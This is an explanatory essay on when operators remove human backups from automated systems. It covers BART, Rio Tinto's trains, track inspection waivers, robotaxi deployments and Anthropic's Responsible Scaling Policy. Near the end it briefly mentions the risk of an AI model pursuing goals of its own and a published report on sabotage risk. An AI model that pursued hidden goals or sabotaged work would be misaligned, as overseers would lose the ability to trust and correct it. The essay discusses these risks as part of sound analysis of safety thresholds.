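BART bought its automatic train control from Westinghouse. Equipment along the track would detect each train and send it a speed command, which the train would follow without a driver. A central computer would manage the schedule, and one attendant would ride in front for emergencies. BART planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour and as little as 90 seconds apart, so the system had to locate every train.

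Three engineers at BART doubted that the train control system would be ready. Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee warned their managers about it, and Robert Bruder reported sloppy work by the contractors who were installing and testing equipment. According to *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, an encyclopedia article, the managers told Hjortsvang and Blankenzee "don't make trouble." In November 1971 the engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART board member. Helix raised them at a board meeting, where a large majority sided with management.

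Management soon identified the three engineers and fired them in March 1972. Gordon Friedlander, who covered the dispute for an engineering magazine, reported Hjortsvang's account that BART's general manager had accused them of disloyalty. The engineers sued for $885,000 and settled for far less.

BART opened that September. On October 2, a crystal oscillator in a train's control equipment failed and produced the wrong speed command. The train ran past the end of the line at Fremont and into a sandpile that BART had put there to stop overrunning trains. Several people were hurt. The engineers had warned about testing and workmanship in general and don't seem to have predicted this failure, but their warnings were reason enough for BART's managers to order an independent review before opening.

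Later investigations found a more dangerous problem. In *Bigger bugs in Bart?*, Friedlander described a report by the research institute Battelle on how several circuits in the train-detection equipment could fail at once. If the system stopped detecting a stationary train, it could send the next one into it at full speed. Friedlander concluded that BART would have to modify and redesign the control system before it could safely run a full service.

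The California Public Utilities Commission would not let BART rely on automatic detection alone. At first, staff used telephones to keep trains apart, holding each one at a station until the train ahead was far enough away. A separate computer system later took over this job. Eventually BART added equipment that kept a section of track marked as occupied until the train appeared in the next section, even if the detection system lost the train in between. With a backup in force, trains began carrying passengers under San Francisco Bay in September 1974, two years after BART opened.

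Keeping trains further apart meant running fewer of them, and BART still offered a limited service six years after opening. BART sued its consultants and suppliers for $237.8 million. *Fixing BART Safety (Bay Area Rapid Transit System)*, an admiring account of one of BART's critics, says BART complained that state officials were needlessly denying commuters the full benefit of the system. The delay did have real drawbacks, including for people who drove instead. But the service BART had promised the public depended on detecting every train, which BART could not yet do.

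### Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto waited about three years longer than planned before it took drivers off its trains. In 2012 it announced AutoHaul, a $518 million project to automate the trains that carry iron ore to the coast from its mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. It expected to save on labor and fuel and to schedule trains more flexibly, according to *Rio Tinto trims iron ore production amid driverless train delays* (Hoyle, 2016). It hoped to have AutoHaul operating in 2015.

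Rio Tinto began testing in 2014, but the software took longer than expected. Engineering News' *World’s biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains* reported that an executive said in April 2016 that the company was working carefully through the upgrades and declined to give a completion date. In early 2017, trains started running autonomously with a driver on board. At the end of that year, Rio Tinto ran a pilot over 100 kilometers of track with nobody on board. Australia's rail safety regulator approved autonomous operation in May 2018, and the company had fully deployed the system by December.

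The cost of waiting is unusually easy to estimate in this case. When Rio Tinto announced the delay, it cut its 2017 production forecast from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million, according to International Railway Journal's *Rio Tinto Pilbara train automation project delayed*. At $50 a tonne, roughly the price of ore after its fall from the 2011 record, the missing 10 to 20 million tonnes would have sold for $500 million to $1 billion, or between one and nearly two times the project's original budget. The real loss was smaller, because Rio Tinto avoided the cost of mining and shipping this ore and could still sell it later. The cost of the project itself also rose, and had reached $940 million by the time the Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* appeared.

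The masking effect applied here too. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reports that when the regulator approved the trains, they were covering about 65 percent of their kilometers autonomously, but with drivers on board who could intervene, and Rio Tinto had reported only one fully driverless run. One trip of 100 kilometers is almost no statistical evidence, so the approval must have rested mainly on an analysis of what could go wrong and on what happened while drivers were watching. In Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, a project manager recalled that winning over the regulator was one of the biggest challenges because there were so many hazards to deal with. Even after approval, Rio Tinto removed the drivers in stages.

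Several things made it easier for Rio Tinto to wait. Drivers kept the ore moving in the meantime, so the company gave up some extra output but could keep operating. It also owned the trains and the track, so a serious crash would have blocked its own route to the ports. In the freight yard, by contrast, most of the harm falls on people outside the firm. No rival was about to get ahead either, since BHP, another large miner in the region, said in 2016 that it had no immediate plans for driverless trains. Rio Tinto's decision to wait is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a competitor were close behind.

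### Who looks at the track

US freight railroads want to replace some visits by track inspectors with automated measurements. Federal rules dating from 1971 generally require inspectors to look at busy track twice a week. The automated equipment, mounted on rail cars or locomotives, measures the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level. It can find small deviations that people cannot see, but it doesn't check most other parts of the track, including the wooden ties, fasteners and switches.

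Starting in 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration let the largest railroads test automated track measurement combined with fewer visual inspections. It later ended most of the tests and refused requests to expand them. A federal appeals court found one refusal, to the railroad BNSF, "arbitrary and capricious," according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, which favors the technology. An advisory group assigned to find a compromise met 11 times and gave up in March 2024.

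Tests at BNSF and Norfolk Southern support adding machines that measure track, but they show much less about whether inspectors are still needed. The railroads claim that safety improved even when inspectors came only twice a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, and BNSF reported "substantial improvements" in defect rates (Federal Register, 2025). A railroad that measures its track more often and repairs what it finds should have fewer geometry defects whether or not it keeps its inspectors.

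In its decision of December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted that several railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during the tests. It reasoned that data from these railroads could not show that fewer inspections would be safe. It therefore let railroads remove part of the backup under a five-year waiver, on stricter terms than they had asked for.

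| | What the railroads requested | What the agency allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to act on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| If defect rates exceed the limit | Two months' grace | Back to twice-weekly inspections the next week |

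The limits per 100 miles tested are 2 geometry defects and 0.1 severe defects, which are those that would force trains to slow down by two or more speed classes. Railroads must report every month, and the agency publishes the reports. The agency also forbids railroads from imposing a temporary speed limit just before the measuring run, so that fewer flaws count as defects, and lifting it afterward without repairing anything. After the first year, the agency will consider whether to allow even fewer visual inspections.

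If inspections are evenly spaced, a flaw that appears at a random time goes an average of 1.75 days before an inspector's next visit under the old rule, and 3.5 days under the waiver. Under the railroads' proposal, the average would have been more than a week. The monthly machine inspection shortens this delay only for geometry defects.

The track workers' union, BMWED, says automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects. It also tallied the railroads' own filings. In the records BNSF submitted before it began operating under the waiver, inspectors found 7,142 defects and machines found 719. Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 and its machines found 35. These totals exaggerate the inspectors' advantage, because inspectors covered the track about eight times a month and the machines may have covered it only once. A loose fastener also counts the same in these totals as a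 flaw that could derail a train.

Only 156 of the defects that BNSF's inspectors found, about 2 percent, concerned geometry. The machines were not being used to look for the kinds of defects that made up the other 98 percent. If all the defects the machines found were geometry defects, they found more than four times as many of these as the inspectors did. The union had conceded in 2021 that BNSF's automated cars found more defects than visual inspections, according to *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. But the inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects, compared with 10 for the machines, perhaps because the inspectors checked the track more often.

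The waiver's main weakness is that its automatic trigger counts only geometry defects, while the inspectors mostly find other kinds. Railroads could meet both limits even if rotten ties and cracked joints went unnoticed for longer. Railroads must report each derailment within 24 hours, and the agency can pause the waiver after derailments, but the agency set no number that would end the experiment. A better test would be to send federal inspectors to a random sample of track on the days when the railroad's own inspector no longer comes, and count the dangerous defects that nobody has reported. That would directly measure what inspectors used to catch on the second weekly visit.

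Railroads also choose how to group their track when they calculate defect rates. BNSF put about 24,000 miles of track into two territories. If each has 12,000 miles, a territory could have 240 geometry defects in a full measuring run and stay within the limit. A bad 100-mile stretch with 20 defects, ten times the permitted rate, would hardly change the average. BMWED objects to these broad groups and says neither BNSF nor Union Pacific supplied the full measurements needed to check their results.

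Union Pacific and BNSF began cutting visual inspections in spring 2026, and CSX and Norfolk Southern joined the waiver that summer. Trains derailed twice on Norfolk Southern track near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after the waiver took effect there in August. But the railroad said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The safety record on that track, whether good or bad, is therefore not evidence about the effect of cutting inspections.

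In May 2026 a House committee voted 35 to 31 to write human inspection requirements into law (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). BMWED says the amendment would require two visual inspections a week, supplemented by automated measurement. The requirement would protect the public if inspectors are as valuable as the union believes, but it would also end the only large test of that belief. The amendment has not become law, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expects work on a long-term transportation bill to continue next year. Union Pacific and BNSF will complete their first year under the waiver in the spring, so Congress could have a year of their reports before it decides.

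## Releasing in stages and pulling back: driverless vehicles

Companies that develop driverless vehicles usually remove their backups in steps, as the railroads are doing with track inspectors. In a *staged release*, each stage exposes more people to the machine than the last, so the company should have to produce more evidence before entering it. The company also needs conditions for going back. A plan for a robotaxi service might look like this:

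| Stage | Condition for entering | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver on board, quiet streets | The software passes simulator and closed-course tests | The test driver misses a hazard, or the software causes a collision |
| Test driver on board, every street in a restricted area | The car completes a set mileage without the driver having to prevent a serious crash | Serious interventions become more common after a software update |
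| No driver, same area | Outside reviewers agree that the software would have coped without the driver | The car causes a serious crash, or a known fault returns after a repair |
| No driver, wider area or new type of road | The injury rate in the old area is below that of people driving on the same roads | The car keeps failing in a new situation, and leaves that area or type of road |

Removing the driver is the hardest step to justify, because a good test driver hides the software's mistakes.

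Under rules California approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash gives 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. The mileage rule therefore guarantees some experience, but manufacturers have to demonstrate safety with the other evidence they submit.

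Before a company lets its test drivers go, it should set the conditions under which it would bring them back. The FAA failed to set such conditions in advance in its trial of Boeing's inspectors.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still at the test-driver stage, and the car had one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

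| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
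| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop, when she was about 350 feet away. A rough calculation from the software's braking limits suggests that the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 140 feet, and it still had that much room 2.5 seconds before impact. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

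Uber had programmed the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms and the company did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was not designed to brake hard to reduce the impact.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

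The operator was therefore almost the only backup. Uber had previously put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the logging simpler, and that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

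The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was playing a television show during the drive, and she looked up about one second before impact. But Uber had reason to expect such distraction. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to lose attention. In roughly the ten months before March 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although managers rarely checked the videos.

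Uber's driverless unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also did the work of a safety manager. Nobody outside operations had to approve removing the second operator, and the change did not have to pass any stated test. The NTSB's findings show that Uber removed this backup to expand testing, which is a form of production pressure, but they do not show that it was trying to save on wages.

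Uber resumed public testing that December at an earlier stage than before the crash. It put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's braking system on, and drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It also set up a separate safety department. According to Uber's simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could have taken all these measures before the crash, though testing would have been slower.

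### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had completed the stages that Uber never did. In September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave it a deployment permit, which let it charge for rides outside a testing program (California DMV, 2021). At first, its driverless cars carried paying passengers only at night and in part of San Francisco.

In spring 2023 Cruise announced that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury than human drivers in similar conditions. That summer it bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers." A million miles is enough to compare rates of minor collisions, but serious collisions are too rare over that distance to show how the cars behave in them.

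In August 2023 the state's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for service at all hours throughout San Francisco. The city's fire chief had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request while the agency investigated. Cruise was under pressure to grow because GM lost more than $700 million on it that quarter.

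On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and that its standard response was to move out of traffic. Pulling over is usually the safe choice, but a human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

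The DMV learned of the dragging from a federal regulator, not from Cruise at their meeting the next day, and obtained the full video on October 13, as California Local reported. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explained that the agency can act immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and that a suspension has no set length. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere.

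Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that employees had meant to play the full video to regulators, but that a bad connection prevented it in some meetings. The employees never mentioned the dragging aloud, preferring to let the video "speak for itself," according to Fortune (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators but found no intentional deception. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal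 investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's finding of no intentional deception.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The crash itself might not have ended the service, since another driver caused the first impact. But Cruise failed to tell regulators what happened next, which gave them reason to doubt its other safety claims, including its figures for the first million miles.

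### Aurora's observer

Aurora, which had bought Uber's driverless unit, postponed its driverless truck launch from the end of 2024 because it had not finished its *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Aurora declared the safety case complete before the launch, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas*.

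Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, insisted that the truck did not need the observer, citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person could intervene if needed, but Aurora stated that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that its software would still do all the driving, including pulling over.

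Aurora's trucks had covered just over 6,000 miles without a driver. Even with no serious failures, that distance would show only that such failures happen less than once in 2,000 miles, so the safety case had to depend on the tests. PACCAR's request did not prove those tests wrong, but the safety case for the driving software also depended on the truck's brakes, steering and wiring, which PACCAR knew better than Aurora did.

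Aurora acted publicly and before anyone was hurt. It gave up its claim to have nobody in the driver's seat, which must have been embarrassing so soon after the launch. The step was fairly cheap, because the trucks could keep hauling freight and an observer was already riding in the back on some trips. PACCAR, which requested the change, had leverage because Aurora needed its trucks. Companies that build their own vehicles, such as Tesla, have no vehicle supplier to make such a request.

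### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). That October, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that most of these employees would be gone from the cars in large parts of Austin by the end of the year. He tied this deadline to no measure of safety, and Tesla does not appear to have published a crash rate or any other result that it had to reach before removing them.

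*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. Tesla missed Musk's date by months and removed the monitors gradually, which suggests some caution. But without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla was waiting for evidence or for working software.

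Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles without a monitor through September, according to the newsletter Motorhead's tally of federal crash filings. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The overall rate, about one crash per 83,000 miles, is about six times the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers. That comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies have to report minor bumps that most people would never mention to the police. These totals therefore don't establish the newsletter's headline claim that the cars are less safe than people, though it may be true.

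The same filings show that Tesla did not remove every human backup. In five crashes, three of them since January 22, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of the five, the operator took control after the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote driving may be a sensible way to move a stuck car, but Tesla should count how often its cars need it, because each case is a situation the car has not been shown to handle on its own.

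In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. Tesla didn't need prior approval for the design, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. A day after the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was evaluating the rollout, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. The agency planned to review the process and data Tesla used to certify the car, according to Holt (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*. NHTSA usually begins its review after a vehicle is in use, whereas an airliner's manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before the plane carries passengers.

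The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of them happened during driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. In October, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and relies on three links to video footage. The agency has not decided whether to investigate further.

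### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has by far the best safety evidence. It publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. Over 127 million miles through September 2025, it calculated that its vehicles had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo researchers, found 92 percent fewer liability claims for injuries over 25 million miles. Insurance claims are a useful check because they come from people seeking compensation, and Waymo does not decide what counts as a claim.

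These figures have limits. Waymo's own staff made the main comparison, although outsiders can check it against federal crash reports. The estimate for human drivers has to account for unreported crashes. The serious-injury figure is based on a small number of crashes. Most of the miles were in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it rarely snows. They were also driven before November 2025, when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public.

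Waymo's main troubles since then have involved situations that the crash rate barely reflects.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | More violations; federal query in November 2026 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Almost 4,000 | More incursions; California freeway ban in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Waymo was still developing a remedy |
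| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Waymo had reportedly sent out an update |

The figures come from Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalls like these are usually software updates, which cost far less than replacing parts in thousands of cars. But an update can fail without anyone noticing at first. Waymo told regulators its school-bus fix was fully in place on November 17, 2025, and NHTSA found most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

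On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the construction site incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company nevertheless stopped freeway rides in every market, and that this was the second time that year it had stopped them in California.

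California withdrew permission for one type of road and left the rest of the service running, much as the Navy restricts a submarine's depth instead of keeping it in port. This was a better way to pull back than the total suspension of Cruise, at least for a company that had not misled its regulator. Yoshida reports in *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire* that a school district asked for a still milder restriction, a pause in robotaxi service during school hours, and that the companies had not agreed. The pause would have cost Waymo some fares but kept its cars away from most school buses until it had a repair that worked.

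KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, a condition nearly as vague as "when we are confident." A more specific condition would require Waymo to send cars with test drivers past 300 different freeway closures without any car entering a closed lane. By the rule of three, that result would give 95 percent confidence that the cars fail at fewer than 1 percent of closures. Regulators could decide that 1 percent is still too many, but Waymo would at least know what it had to show.

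### Does delay cost lives?

The best argument against strict safety thresholds is that if driverless cars already crash less than people do, each extra month of testing allows deaths that the cars would have prevented. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit institute, describes a model by RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. In one example, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve with experience, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total is 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they examined, though not always in the near term.

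Kalra's husband was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed. This is a reason to check the model's assumptions. The important one is that the cars really are 10 percent safer when they go on sale. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

A 10 percent improvement is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose that human drivers would cause *N* deaths over some distance and the machines cause 0.9*N*. Chance alone makes the machines' total vary by about √(0.9*N*). To show the improvement with 95% confidence, the difference has to exceed 1.645 times that variation:

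0.1*N* > 1.645 × √(0.9*N*), so *N* > 244.

Human drivers in the US average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 244 deaths in roughly 20 billion miles. Waymo's 4,488 cars would need 90 years to drive that far if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so counting them would show sooner whether the cars are safer. A company whose cars prevent four-fifths of injuries can show this within a few years, as Waymo has on city streets. A demanding safety threshold therefore delays cars that are much safer than human drivers far less than cars that are only slightly safer.

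The argument for launching early also depends on the company's safety record. Waymo has shown a lower injury rate than human drivers on surface streets in a few cities, so keeping its cars off those streets for long would probably lead to more injuries. It has not published comparable evidence for freeways. Tesla has not shown a lower rate anywhere with data that outsiders can check. Uber's car in 2018 could not reliably recognize a pedestrian. An executive who cites road deaths to justify an early launch is usually assuming a safety record that the company does not yet have.

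RAND's large totals come from a 20-year delay across a whole country, while most of the disputes here concerned months and small fleets. If we again assume 50,000 miles per car, human drivers covering the Waymo fleet's distance would be involved in about three deaths a year. Pausing the entire fleet for a year might lead to two or three more deaths, and pausing only its freeway rides for a few months would lead to far fewer. Supporters of early release can fairly answer that the software improves with the miles it drives, so a short pause may postpone much larger benefits. But the cars could still collect miles with Uber's second operator or Tesla's monitors on board, though each mile was more expensive.

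Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Cruise's collapse was a small version of this. She concluded that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a point in that range by law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and for safer roads overall.

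This is stricter than matching the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In the United States, about 30 percent of road deaths involve a drunk driver. Sober drivers cover nearly all the miles and account for the other 70 percent, so their death rate is roughly 30 percent below the average. A car that was 10 percent safer than average, like those in RAND's early scenario, would be more dangerous than an ordinary sober driver. A passenger who switches from a sober taxi driver to that car is less safe, even if road deaths fall nationally because fewer drunk people drive.

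The British standard also applies to driving that doesn't show up in crash statistics. A careful driver does not pass a school bus with its stop sign out, let alone do it again after a warning. A Waymo that does so fails the standard on that point, even if the fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would.

The standard is hard to measure. Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so officials will have to estimate their crash rate or judge the vehicles situation by situation. Either method leaves room for argument, and a government eager to attract the industry could choose a lenient estimate. Much depends on the details of the safety principles. The government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so the standard has had little use in practice.

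The Act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company that said nothing when a video failed to load during a briefing to a regulator would risk prosecution under that rule.

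## Holding a threshold when competitors may not: AI companies

California could order Cruise's cars off the road and Waymo's off the freeway, but no US regulator has to approve a new AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, called *frontier models*, have therefore mostly set their own safety thresholds. They also compete closely, so one that waits for better safeguards may see a competitor release a similar model first. Rio Tinto, by contrast, could take three extra years over its driverless trains partly because no rival was about to overtake it.

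These thresholds usually specify a dangerous capability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have ready when a model reaches it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to need safeguards that the company had not yet built. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

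The promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

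Anthropic also made smaller changes, which are listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it put ASL-3 into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Both changes may have been sensible, but the company made the first just after missing a requirement and the second just before it had to meet one.

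By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to a more important threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

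### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on February 24, 2026.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless rivals go ahead without equivalent safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
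| Threshold for automated AI research | Does an entry-level researcher's job | Compresses two years of AI progress into one |
| Public report on overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Outside review of that report | None | Only if the model is extremely capable and the report heavily redacted |

The company also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

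Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness. Third, the higher safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible." In the policy itself, it added that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

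A revision passes the freight yard test for honesty if the firm would make the same change without the saving. Only Anthropic's first reason comes close to passing. Learning that a measure is ambiguous is a good reason to replace it, though the ambiguity could equally have justified more caution, as it did when European regulators rejected single-pilot cruising. The other two reasons concern the disadvantages of keeping the promise, and a rival's speed does not make a Claude model any safer. Anthropic still announced the change openly and kept its existing safeguards.

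Later versions strengthened the oversight a little. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, according to Anthropic (2026).

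Some evidence suggests that the nonbinding goals motivate people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a stake in the company's success, but he also helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He wrote that their main goals had been to push companies to build safeguards sooner and to give lawmakers something to copy, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause.

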